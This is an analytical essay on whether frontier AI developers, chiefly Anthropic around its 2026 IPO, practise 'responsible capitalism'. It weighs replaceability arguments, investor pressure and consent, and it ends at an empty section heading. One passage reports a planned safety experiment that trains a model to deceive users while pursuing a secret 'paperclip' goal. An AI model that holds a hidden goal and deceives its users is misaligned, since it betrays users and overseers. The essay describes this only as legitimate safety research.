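# Responsible Capitalism and AI Developers: A Coherent Model or a Cover for Competition?

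## What "responsible capitalism" means for AI developers

Responsible capitalism is the claim that a profit-seeking firm can accept limits on profit for the public good, beyond what the law requires, and still compete. Several frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, make a similar claim about themselves. They sell AI to businesses and consumers and raise enormous sums from investors, but say they put safety, privacy and the public interest first.

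Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude models, makes the claim most insistently. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. KIOS's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the company sold 956 million shares at $83 each, its founders sold another 23 million, and planned private placements with companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia took the total past $107 billion. That makes it the largest initial public offering (IPO, a company's first sale of shares to the public) on record, though the margin depends on what is counted. The total without the private placements is about $81 billion, and figures for the previous record, SpaceX's listing in June, range from $75 billion in the KIOS article to $86 billion in Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

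The prospectus for this sale, which Anthropic had filed on 26 October, gave 93 pages to risk factors. These included the danger that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", the Associated Press noted in a report on WPXI. After reading the filing closely, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that it mentions existential risk only briefly and tries to sound as much as possible like a normal company's filing. Even so, Anthropic told investors that its industry's product might end humanity, asked them for money to build more of it, and offered its own caution as a reason to invest. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said on the day of the listing that the pull between safety and progress was one of the "central tensions at the heart of the company".

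### The companies and their promises

Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI in 2021 because they doubted it was on a path to develop AI safely. OpenAI, which Sam Altman runs, began in 2015 as a nonprofit, released ChatGPT in 2022 and remains Anthropic's closest rival. Google builds its Gemini models at DeepMind and can fund them from its advertising business. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, became known in AI for releasing models anyone could download. Elon Musk's AI developer, xAI, is now called SpaceXAI. In China, DeepSeek, Alibaba and others compete with the American companies, often with models free to download.

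These rivals do a lot of business with one another. Google was to be a buyer in Anthropic's private placements. Anthropic has also agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing capacity from SpaceXAI, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Money that a careful firm pays for a competitor's computers can fund the competitor's models, which complicates the idea of good firms beating bad ones.

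When Amodei opened the first day of trading, he said that Anthropic would pace its work, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe. This was a voluntary commitment, a public promise that no law requires and that the company can usually change. A safety framework is a far more detailed voluntary commitment, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and which safeguards each one requires. Anthropic calls its own the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that it was the first of its kind and that the other companies followed within a few months.

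Legal form is a different sort of promise because a court may rule on it. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations (The Korea Times, *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records*, 2026). A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose and the interests of those the company affects. Few such companies have gone public, and those that have are much smaller than Anthropic.

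### Where the phrase comes from

The idea that a business owes society more than obedience to the law predates the computer industry's interest in it. In his 1953 book *Social Responsibilities of the Businessman*, Howard Bowen asked what executives owed the public when making decisions, and the book became the starting point for the field of corporate social responsibility. In 1984 R. Edward Freeman set out stakeholder theory, which holds that managers should consider everyone who affects the firm or is affected by it, including workers, suppliers and neighbours, and not just shareholders. John Mackey, a founder of the grocery chain Whole Foods, and the business professor Raj Sisodia popularised "conscious capitalism" with a 2013 book of that name. They also predicted that firms with a purpose beyond profit would earn more in the long run.

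The phrase "responsible capitalism" became prominent in British politics after the financial crisis. Ed Miliband, then leader of the Labour opposition, asked in his 2011 party conference speech whether his listeners were on the side of "the producers or the predators", a line that The Independent later defended as more careful than its reputation. That November, in *Don’t believe those who would tell you that any change in course*, he called for a "more responsible, productive capitalism" and insisted that the argument was hard-headed. On 19 January 2012 the Conservative prime minister, David Cameron, said in *Cameron’s ‘moral capitalism’ speech in full* that he had been promising responsible capitalism for three years, and asked for markets that were "fair as well as free". Eaton (2012), in *Cameron’s hollow speech on “popular capitalism”*, called the speech an audacious bid to seize Labour's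 territory. In November the coalition's business secretary, Vince Cable, gave a speech to pension funds titled *Responsible capitalism*. He used the phrase in a narrower and more technical sense, in which investors look to long-term value and companies earn the trust that markets need, while self-interest remains perfectly respectable.

Labour, the Conservatives and a Liberal Democrat minister all adopted "responsible capitalism" as a slogan within about a year, so it probably rules out very little. The historian Bryce Evans called the term "all-too-malleable" in *'Responsible capitalism'* (2012) and advised Ed Miliband to drop it. The economist Ann Pettifor, in *Ed Miliband was right to identify 'responsible capitalism' as a major challenge* (2015), found little to fault in its ethics but thought it thin as policy, because it needed a government that would actually manage the economy towards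 it.

Miliband applied the phrase to a technology company in May 2013, at a Google event outside London. He described a responsible capitalism in which companies pursue profit but "we recognise our responsibilities to each other", and argued that a responsible company must do more than obey the letter of the law. *Ed Miliband’s Google Speech* (2013) quotes Google's 2004 prospectus, which included the phrase "Don't be evil" and promised a company that does good things for the world even if it forgoes some short-term gains. Miliband complained that Google had paid £6 million in British corporation tax on sales of £3.2 billion in 2011. Eric Schmidt, Google's executive chairman, replied later that day that governments, not companies, should decide tax policy (*Google boss says company is doing 'right thing' on tax*, 2013).

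AI developers have not adopted "responsible capitalism" as a name for what they do, and the phrase has no settled use in writing about them. It serves as an umbrella term for claims they make in other words. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told business students in May 2026 that being in business "doesn't have to be in tension with doing good", according to The Stanford Daily's *Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei urges students to combine innovation with responsibility* (2026). She called this "a very new idea", but it is at least as old as Google's prospectus, and Bowen would have recognised it. AI companies do, however, attach higher stakes to the idea than earlier companies did.

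### Consistency, stability and truth

People who argue about responsible AI companies often talk past each other because they are answering different questions. One is whether the idea is consistent, meaning that a single firm can hold both aims and knows how to rank them when they conflict. Another is whether it is stable, meaning that a firm run this way can survive against rivals that are not. A third is whether it accurately describes a particular firm.

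Consistency is the easiest to defend, up to a point. A restaurant can want to make money and still refuse to serve spoiled fish. The harder question is how a developer ranks safety against revenue. It might give safety a veto, so that no amount of revenue buys the release of a model that fails its tests, or it might weigh the two and accept some risk for some revenue. The law of public benefit corporations points towards weighing. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes the Delaware rules as requiring the company to balance investors' interests with a wider good, but that requirement doesn't settle how much of one is worth how much of the other. Dario Amodei's promise to take "as long as is necessary" sounds like a veto, but a comparison he made the same day sounds like weighing. He told CNBC that AI now lets a driver who used to do 60 miles an hour do 200, and that Anthropic's approach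 is to say "maybe let's only drive at 90", which is still 50% faster than before.

A firm might also deny that safety and profit conflict. Daniela Amodei came close to this when her Stanford interviewer asked whether safety and revenue were in tension. She answered that few businesses want unsafe models and that "it's actually really good for business to be safe". Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) summarised an interview in which her brother made the same argument, that companies want models they can control and understand. The argument may well be right, but if safety were always profitable, a perfectly selfish company would be just as safe, and responsible capitalism would place no limit on profit. The idea of responsible capitalism therefore has content only when the two aims conflict. Daniela Amodei gave an example when she said that it was uncomfortable to tell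 a customer who wants a new model that it would be irresponsible to release it yet.

They differ most clearly over harm to people who are not customers. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit of a firm's activity that falls on people outside the transaction. The textbook case is pollution, where businesses could profit while society bore the costs, as The Business Times' *When corporate efficiency becomes an economic risk* puts it. A bank that buys an AI system has good reason to demand that it not leak the bank's data, but much less reason to pay extra to stop a stranger from using the same developer's models to attack a hospital. The risks in Anthropic's prospectus, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, are largely of this second kind, and customers' demand for safe products gives developers only limited reason to prevent them. The argument over who should bear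 such costs was already public in October 2026, when Bremmer's *AI, capitalism, and who pays the price* (2026) discussed Altman's remark that people need to accept some harm from AI because the benefits outweigh it.

Externalities also make stability doubtful. A firm needs a course of action that keeps harm to outsiders below a limit and brings in enough money to stay at the frontier. Responsible capitalism is consistent if at least one such course exists. But how much money is enough depends partly on rivals. If a competitor ignores the limit and spends the savings on a better model, the careful firm needs more revenue, and there may be no course left that satisfies both conditions. The economics writer Chris Dillow made a related objection to Miliband in 2011. As Left Futures (2011) presented it, incentives and selection effects produce the bad values at the top of business. Selection can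 do this without anybody being wicked, as long as the less scrupulous get ahead more often.

In AI, competitive pressure comes from the need to raise capital as well as to win customers. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, begins with the race that ChatGPT set off, in which Microsoft put $10 billion into OpenAI within a few months and Anthropic also raised large sums. According to *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, an article on the Greek financial site Newmoney, Anthropic's prospectus lists drift from its mission under competitive pressure as a risk to the company. Mowshowitz reads the same document as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to get AI systems to help build their successors. On his reading, it also says that Anthropic will not slow down on its own beyond admitting outside evaluators,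 because the rest has to happen across the industry. That is in some tension with the promise at the opening bell. Perhaps one statement concerns the speed of the whole field and the other concerns the checks on a single model. If not, the company doubts that its own position is stable.

Whether the description is true of a given firm depends on its conduct, and neither of the other answers settles it. A firm can claim a consistent ideal without following it. Parmy Olson of Bloomberg, quoted in The Week's *Anthropic*, recalls that after Facebook's 2012 IPO Mark Zuckerberg kept invoking the mission of "connecting people" while he rolled out harmful tricks to keep users scrolling. Wanting to connect people is coherent, but if Olson is right, the mission did not govern what the company did. Falsely claiming an ideal may even be the most stable arrangement, since it takes so little effort to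 keep up.

It is just as possible for a developer's directors to be sincere and for competition to weaken their commitment anyway. Suppose they hold a model back for six months, a rival releases something similar, customers leave, and the next round of investment goes to the rival. The directors then shorten the next delay to six weeks. An observer who inspected the company in its first year would still have found a responsible firm. So even good evidence that one company is sincere or hypocritical does not show whether responsible capitalism can last.

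There are four positions in the dispute. Anthropic's founders hold that a careful firm can win business because it is careful, and that its success will lead rivals to copy its standards. The Financial Times' *AI companies are just companies* argues that AI developers will maximise shareholders' returns up to the limits of the law, and that when principle conflicts with profit, "profit will win every time". More suspicious critics think the language of responsibility mainly protects the companies that use it. The New Republic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He’s Building a God*, for example, presents Amodei as a chief executive like any other who wants to write his own rules. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Separating AI’s Technological Problems From its Capitalism Problems*, set aside whether to trust AI companies and call for structural change in the systems around those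 companies, a position close to the view that responsibility has to come from law.

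## The case for competing as the careful firm

In making the case for Anthropic, Dario Amodei argues that if careful people refuse to build powerful AI, they give up its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, but if they build it too fast, they are reckless. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that Anthropic has looked for "a middle way". The company would build carefully, succeed commercially, and so make safety something on which AI companies compete. He hopes this will lead to what he calls a race to the top, in which one firm's safety practices push its rivals to match or exceed them.

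His sister Daniela told the same story at Stanford in May 2026. She defined AI safety as "a form of radical responsibility for the technology that we're developing", according to The Stanford Daily, and said that it had felt easier to start a new company on those lines than to stay at OpenAI. From their essays and interviews one can put together five premises:

1. Somebody will build powerful AI whether or not any particular careful group takes part.
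2. Research on making AI safe needs access to the most capable models.
3. Those models cost so much to train that only a firm with large revenue, or with investors who expect it, can pay.
4. A careful firm that succeeds can set norms for its rivals, inform lawmakers and attract talented people.
5. Customers want models they can rely on, so the firm's care helps it to earn the revenue.

Amodei (2026) concludes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a company run this way could make the overall risk from AI lower than if the company did not exist.

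OpenAI's founders made an earlier version of this argument. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk, in an email later released in their litigation, that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". OpenAI added in its 2018 charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because advocacy alone would not be enough. At first the founders lacked the commercial half of the argument. They set OpenAI up as a nonprofit, found that computing power cost more than donors would give, and created a profit-seeking arm in 2019. Anthropic's founders then left OpenAI and made much the same argument, with OpenAI in Google's place.

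### Would somebody else build it?

Amodei told TIME in 2024 that AI is made from simple components and that "anyone can build it if they have enough money". In November 2026 he still thought a pause was neither feasible nor desirable. Dave Karpf (2026) rejects this premise in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, arguing that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable because regulation changes which uses of a technology make money. Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic, quoted in The Week, goes further and accuses the industry's leaders of holding the public "hostage" with talk of unstoppable progress.

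The history also casts some doubt on the premise that AI was coming anyway. Karen Hao argues in *Empire of AI* (2025) that before ChatGPT, only OpenAI was willing to spend enormous sums on ever-larger language models. Google had invented the underlying technique but held back. Amodei led the OpenAI team that built GPT-3, and by Hao's account he urged the company to scale up its language models as fast as possible while delaying their release. If she is right, some of the people who thought AI was coming anyway are part of the reason it came when it did.

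By 2026 it is much harder to deny that somebody will build advanced AI whether or not Anthropic does. Half a dozen American and Chinese companies could carry on if Anthropic left. But a defender of Anthropic needs something close to a stronger claim, that somebody would build it just as soon without Anthropic.

### What the careful firm gets from the frontier

The best illustration of the second premise is an experiment that Vox watched Anthropic plan in 2023. Evan Hubinger, a research scientist there, wanted to train a version of Claude to deceive its users. The model would have a public goal, to give helpful and harmless answers, and a secret one, to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible. Hubinger would then apply the standard training method, in which human preferences steer a model's behaviour, and see whether the deception survived. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, warned him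 not to assume that it would, since training might remove deception simply because it is inefficient. To settle the question, they had to run the experiment on a model capable of deception. Kaplan said safety research was "very, very bottlenecked" by the need for experiments on frontier models.

That is a good argument for access to a frontier model, but a researcher can have access without owning the model. Anthropic now works with embedded evaluators, outside assessors who get continuing access to a developer's staff, data and unreleased models. If the other developers had offered such access in 2021, a safety institute with no products might have done the same experiments. Perhaps they never would have, in which case the founders had to build their own models. Even so, Anthropic said that only about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work in a sample week of July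 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Computing power is a crude measure, since some safety research needs little of it. Still, a company that justifies frontier models by the safety research they allow would be more convincing if the share were larger.

The third premise is the least controversial. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic's IPO pitch embraces AI's promise and peril* puts its spending commitments in the coming years at more than $500 billion. Nobody raises such sums from donors. But investors make demands, and taking their money can be embarrassing. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, recounts a message, published by Wired in July 2025, in which Amodei explained to his employees why he was reluctantly seeking money from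 Gulf states. He wrote that "No bad person should ever profit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. His scruples about Gulf investors had eased by the time he spoke to The Economist that month, in an interview that Mint carried. In early 2026 he called the pressure to survive economically while keeping the company's values "just incredible", a remark that Briefly reprinted from Fortune.

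The money is supposed to give the company influence as well as pay for models. Amodei writes that Anthropic has hired thousands of people, many of whom came because of a responsible practice the company was known for. He asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was, and he says that after a few such conversations those companies become much more interested in it. According to Kahn, the mission also helps Anthropic keep its staff at a time when Meta has reportedly offered experienced researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Rivals did publish safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's, though that doesn't show how useful the frameworks have been.

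The recruiting story is plausible, and the mechanism is real and takes few resources, but the story is Amodei's account of his own influence. Zvi Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to cite the practices it cares about, so rivals may get a false picture of what recruits want. Anthropic does not promise investors that the influence will work. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, its prospectus lists among the risks that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar safety measures.

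### The replaceability argument

The premises so far describe what a careful firm could do at the frontier. Whether it should be there depends on the replaceability argument, according to which it is acceptable for a careful group to build a risky technology because someone less careful would otherwise build it.

When Anthropic's founders started their company, OpenAI and Google's laboratories stayed open, so the careful firm joined the careless ones as an additional competitor. A chemist who takes a post at a weapons laboratory, by contrast, keeps another chemist out of it. The founders therefore have to compare a race that includes them with one that does not, rather than just comparing their own conduct with that of a worse firm in their place.

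An example with invented numbers shows what the comparison involves. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% if the careful firm stays out. If it enters, there is a one-third chance that it ends up leading the field, and in that case the risk is 6%. In the remaining two-thirds of cases somebody else leads, the firm's presence has sped up the race, and the risk is some other number, x. The total risk with the firm in the race is then

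(1/3 × 6%) + (2/3 × x) = 2% + 2x/3.

This is less than 10% only if x is below 12%. So entry lowers the overall risk if the extra competition adds one percentage point to the risk when the firm fails to lead, but raises it if the competition adds three points.

The same calculation works for any numbers. Write b for the risk without the firm, c for the risk when it leads and is still careful, and p for the chance of that happening. Entry lowers the total risk only if

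x − b < p/(1 − p) × (b − c).

The good the firm does when it succeeds, multiplied by the odds of success, must be greater than the harm it does when it fails. In the example, the odds are one to two and the good is four points, so the harm must be less than two points.

The condition that the firm is *still careful* matters a great deal. The one-third chance assumed that a firm which reaches the front will behave as it promised at the start. Suppose instead that there is only an even chance of this, and that otherwise the firm has become like its rivals, so the risk under its leadership is also x. The chance of a careful leader then falls to one in six, and x now has to be below 10.8%. The table varies the chance that the firm stays careful and keeps the other figures fixed.

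| Chance that the firm leads and stays careful | Entry lowers the total risk only if x is below |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 14% |
| 1 in 3 | 12% |
| 1 in 6 | 10.8% |
| 1 in 10 | 10.4% |

A firm that is unlikely to succeed can therefore justify almost no acceleration. Anthropic and its critics disagree mostly about the size of x and the chance that the firm stays careful, and people who agree about everything else can still reach opposite conclusions.

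Amodei's best reply is that x might be *below* 10%. He maintains that the race to the top still has some effect, though a weaker one, when the careful firm is not in front. If the firm's example reduces the risk from whoever leads by more than its competition adds to it, then entry lowers the risk however small the firm's chance of winning. But he also concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field". Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, which draws others into both races, even though by Amodei's own admission it could improve rivals' conduct from second place. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic's "top" is still woefully inadequate, which implies that the 6% in the example is too optimistic.

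Nobody can measure x, because nobody can observe the race without Anthropic. The evaluation group METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). This shows that a frontier developer speeds up its own work considerably, but x depends on how much faster OpenAI or Google moves because Anthropic is there, which METR's finding doesn't measure.

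Two further points count against the entrant. First, the benefits of AI, which Amodei cites whenever he makes the case, are mostly irrelevant to this comparison. If others will build powerful AI anyway, they will also bring most of the cures, and a careful firm can claim credit only for the cures that come sooner or more safely because of it. Second, the people who estimate p and x are the people who want to found the company. Anyone who thinks he is more careful than the present leader can choose estimates that favor entering. Altman made this calculation about Google and the Amodeis made it about OpenAI, and each new entrant joins a more crowded race than the last.

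### Holding back Claude in 2022

In the summer of 2022 Anthropic, then a company of about 50 people, finished training a chatbot more powerful than anything Amodei had seen, which the staff named Claude. TIME reports that he kept it in internal safety testing instead of releasing it, partly to avoid setting off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. About three months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. TIME estimates that Amodei's decision to wait probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Anthropic gave the first Claude only to users it had approved, and opened Claude 2 to the general public in July 2023.

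People in AI safety took the episode as a sign that Anthropic would put safety ahead of money, and it is real evidence of that. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that waiting had "real commercial consequences" but set the culture of the company. The evidence is a little weaker because nobody knew in the summer of 2022 that a chatbot would become one of the fastest-selling products in history, so Amodei could not have known how much he was giving up. Anthropic also had few customers or shareholders to disappoint. A firm with $800 billion of computing to pay for faces a different choice when it has a finished model ready to release.

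The episode also supports the replaceability argument's premise that somebody else will build the technology, since another developer did so within a few months. But it is equally a reason to doubt that one careful firm can slow a race by holding back. Amodei told TIME of the decision to hold back, "I suspect it was the right thing to do", but added that it was not totally clear-cut.

### Objections that do not turn on the sum

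Even if entering the field would have better consequences than staying out, some philosophers would say that a person may be wrong to take part. Bernard Williams gave the classic case in his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George, a chemist with a family to support, can't find work. An older colleague offers to recommend him to a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague points out that if he refuses, the job will go to another man who will pursue the research with more zeal. On a simple count of consequences, George should obviously take the job. Williams objected that each of us is specially responsible for what we ourselves do. He argued that requiring George to set aside his deepest convictions whenever other people's plans change which choice has the best consequences is an attack on his integrity, meaning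 the connection between what he believes in and how he acts.

The Amodeis can reply that, unlike George, they don't abhor what they build. Dario Amodei lost his father to a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI can cure many more, so he is acting on his convictions by building it carefully. This reply seems right, and it shows that the force of the objection depends on the person. The objection is stronger against an employee who thinks nobody should be building such systems and stays because a replacement would care less. Hubinger may be closer to George, since he puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity within ten years above 10%, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*. Another reply, which applies to George too, is that if refusing keeps his hands clean but leaves other people in greater danger, they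 might reasonably ask why his integrity should come at their expense.

Jonathan Glover examined the excuse in a 1975 paper called *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He imagined a hundred armed bandits who raid a village at lunchtime, each taking one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, troubled by conscience, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the difference any one bandit makes, yet the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that we have to count small contributions to a large harm. He also discussed a principle he took from Solzhenitsyn, that a person may be unable to keep a lie out of the world but can refuse to bring it in himself.

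Anthropic's defenders claim that the company makes a good difference, which is bolder than claiming it makes none and is at least open to evidence. Glover's bandits still show that they must count even very small harms. If the catastrophe were human extinction, a tenth of a percentage point of extra risk would amount to eight million expected deaths in a world of eight billion, so an entrant can't ignore its effect on the race just because it speeds it up only slightly. A firm that includes such small increments in x has answered the point about the beans, but no estimate of x could satisfy someone who holds the Solzhenitsyn principle.

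A related charge is complicity. Christopher Kutz argued in *Complicity* (2000) that people are accountable for what a group does when they knowingly take part in it, even if their own part made no difference. His example was the bombing of Dresden, where no single bomber crew could have saved the city by staying home. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) reports a debate in which the AI safety commentator Liron Shapira makes a similar charge against Anthropic. He grants that its employees are sincere, but says that if the people most worried about AI are building it, "that makes it okay for anybody to build AI".

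Rival AI firms help one another. Anthropic, for example, has agreed to pay SpaceXAI, a rival, for computing capacity. This weakens the reply that rivals, unlike the crews over Dresden, have no common plan and so are not complicit in each other's recklessness merely by competing. Shapira's point is also partly factual. If Anthropic's example gives cover to worse developers, that belongs in x with the other downsides of entry. Rob Miles, who was debating him, thought Anthropic was well placed to work on the safety problem but still said it would be better if nobody were progressing towards superintelligence. That position is coherent, because a person can think the race is wrong and also think that, given the race, it is better to have a careful firm in it, provided they keep saying the race should stop.

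The lack of consent is the hardest of these objections to answer. The Los Angeles Times reports that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026, wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". The people he meant had not agreed to the gamble, and most of them will never own a share. Amodei accepts much of this. He has called AI development an experiment and said he is "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making such decisions, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. He told TIME that Anthropic's structure lets it do the right thing by people outside a transaction who never consented to it.

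A careful firm could reply that nobody consented to the 10% either, and that people would presumably agree, if asked, to a firm really lowering everyone's risk. This reply works only for a firm that wants public authorities to have the power to refuse. Doctors may presume consent when they operate on an unconscious patient because the patient can't answer and the matter can't wait. The public can answer, and it has legislatures. A company that relies on what people *would* agree to, when it could help ask them, owes them a serious effort to do so. Amodei says that society must have a say and has proposed legislation. Karpf would answer that a man whose company is winning the race should not decide how fast it goes.

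### Does safety sell?

The argument so far assumes that a careful firm can cover its costs. The Amodeis say that care is good business, and their main evidence is Anthropic's success with corporate customers. Anthropic claimed more than 300,000 of these customers by late 2025. A survey by Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor, put its share of the enterprise market at about a third, against 25% for OpenAI and about 20% for Google. OpenAI disputes these figures. But Anthropic was also ahead in data that both companies gave their investors, with $3.1 billion in revenue from selling direct access to its models for use in other firms' software, against $2.9 billion for OpenAI.

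Kahn's article has the best testimony on why these customers chose Anthropic. Nick Johnston of Salesforce said that the company's clients, especially in finance and health care, pushed it towards Anthropic because they felt the model was more secure than its competitors. Kahn adds that independent safety benchmarks support this view. But the design company Figma chose Claude for a new product because it wrote better code. The drug maker Novo Nordisk tested a range of models and built a system around Claude that cut the time to compile a clinical trial report from at least 12 weeks to about 10 minutes. Microsoft found Claude better with spreadsheets and slides. Kahn concludes that Claude has won business largely because it does better at tasks that businesses care about.

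When Anthropic's executives explain how safety attracts customers, they tend to mean reliability. Kate Jensen, who runs its operations in the Americas, described the customer's question as "Does the model do what you asked it to do?" A company that buys an AI system wants it to follow instructions, get facts right and keep secrets, all of which protect the customer. Buyers have little reason to pay for protecting third parties from misuse or loss of control, because that benefit is an externality.

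Protecting customers and protecting the public do overlap. A model that resists attempts to talk it out of its rules will protect a bank's data and will also refuse to help with a biological weapon. Fortune (2026) says that many of the steps Anthropic took against catastrophic risks also made its models more reliable and controllable, which big companies like. The Amodeis' argument is strongest where one technique does both, because the public is then protected without paying for it when the bank buys the model.

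Other precautions do nothing for the buyer. Anthropic removes certain scientific papers on dangerous viruses from Claude's training data, but a bank using Claude won't notice the difference. One of its teams investigates suspicious users, and has caught Chinese hackers using Claude to break into Vietnamese infrastructure and North Korean fraudsters using it to get jobs at American companies. In both cases, customers were harming people who weren't customers. A delayed release is even worse for the buyer, as Daniela Amodei admitted at Stanford.

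Showing that buyers pay for safety in this second sense would require a customer who accepted a higher price or a weaker model to protect outsiders. None of the customers in Kahn's article did so. They paid more for accuracy, and he warns that they might stop as the gap between models narrows, since rivals are considerably cheaper. Something like this happened in the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic's revenue growth slowed to 45% over three months. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to rivals' and OpenAI's newest one was impressive. That is one commentator's reading of one quarter, but it suggests that customers choose models for their performance. Many of Anthropic's largest customers can also leave easily because, as Dagens PS notes, they have no long-term contract.

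Third-party safety may also lead to profit more slowly, through reputation. Ravi Mhatre of Lightspeed Venture Partners, a large investor in Anthropic, told The Economist in 2025 that the company's caution would pay off when models go badly wrong. He may be right, but according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, even if Anthropic's own models were not involved. A careful firm that had paid for its own precautions would then still suffer because a rival lacked them. In the same prospectus, Anthropic says it believes the market will reward safe AI, and also calls safety work "resource-intensive", with unclear returns.

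## The case that AI companies behave like any other company

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei promised that the company "will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Some critics believe he means it but still expect the company to bend. In their structural view, investors, customers and rivals reward developers that move fast and deprive slower ones of money and business, so the industry behaves as if its leaders cared only about profit.

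The Financial Times columnist who calls AI developers "just companies" is sure that Amodei sincerely wants to steer AI away from bad outcomes. But he is also sure that Amodei's words are "just noise" to anyone trying to predict how the conflict between profit and safety will turn out. He argues that corporate capitalism works this way by design, and that it has made people free and prosperous because profit and the common good usually coincide. They conflict when there are externalities, which companies pay for only when somebody forces them to.

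Armen Alchian pointed out in *Uncertainty, Evolution and Economic Theory* (1950) that economists don't need to assume that businesspeople try to maximise profit. Firms that happen to cover their costs survive and the others disappear, so the survivors will be those that behaved profitably, whatever their owners intended. This argument holds only if losses drive firms out quickly enough to affect which ones remain, so whether it applies to AI depends on how strong the pressures on developers are.

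### How the pressure reaches a developer

A frontier developer can't train its next model without raising money. The columnist notes that investors demand a high return and know that the industry will soon need more money. Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic's backers as Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, several venture capital firms and the sovereign wealth funds of Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi. The technology companies on that list also sell chips or computing power to Anthropic, and some build rival models. Such a supplier has little reason to reserve billions of dollars' worth of computers for a customer that might finish a model and decide not to release it. It could use the machines itself or rent them to a less scrupulous developer.

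One of Anthropic's financing deals penalizes the company for slow sales. Under a March 2026 agreement, Anthropic can cover some of the rent on its Broadcom equipment by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion in convertible notes, which are loans the lender can turn into shares. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026), which relays a report in Fortune, gives the usual interest rate as 9%. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13%, and the notes can convert into shares at 85% of the market price. On the full $42 billion, the extra interest would be about $1.7 billion a year. The same penalty would apply if Anthropic missed the conditions because it had held back a model for safety reasons.

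Investors can also influence a chief executive they can't dismiss. They can decline to buy the company's next bond, and a chief executive who knows this may become less cautious without being asked. The columnist goes further, predicting that if Amodei or Altman strikes a balance between safety and competition that displeases investors, "they will be sacked". This is wrong as stated for Anthropic, because the founders control 50.1% of the ordinary votes and a trust with no financial stake elects most of the board. OpenAI's history fits the prediction only loosely, since its board dismissed Altman in 2023 and took him back within days, after most of the staff and Microsoft had sided with him.

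Competition for customers works faster. Muppidi and Huang's *Future in motion* recounts that in late 2025 demand for Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, left the company short of computing power, so it limited free use of its products and raised some prices. Amodei said at the time that a shortage could send customers to competitors. On 9 November 2026, ten days before the listing, Anthropic released two new versions of its best model, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports the release alongside Amodei's statement, two months earlier, that "we must slow the pace" at which AI models improve. A structural critic would say that the company can't skip a product cycle. The example is mild, though, because Anthropic promoted the new versions for their cost and speed, and offered Mythos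 only to organisations it had vetted.

Owning shares gives employees a reason to want speed. The listing made thousands of Anthropic employees millionaires, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. An engineer with $4 million in shares loses $400,000 if postponing a launch lowers the share price by a tenth, and it may be her job to argue for postponing it. Many employees have pledged shares to charity, and Mowshowitz explains that Anthropic gives its staff special votes almost entirely in proportion to these pledges. The pledges weaken the selfish motive, but an employee who plans to give her shares to malaria research still has a strong reason to want them to be worth a lot.

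### The bill for computing power

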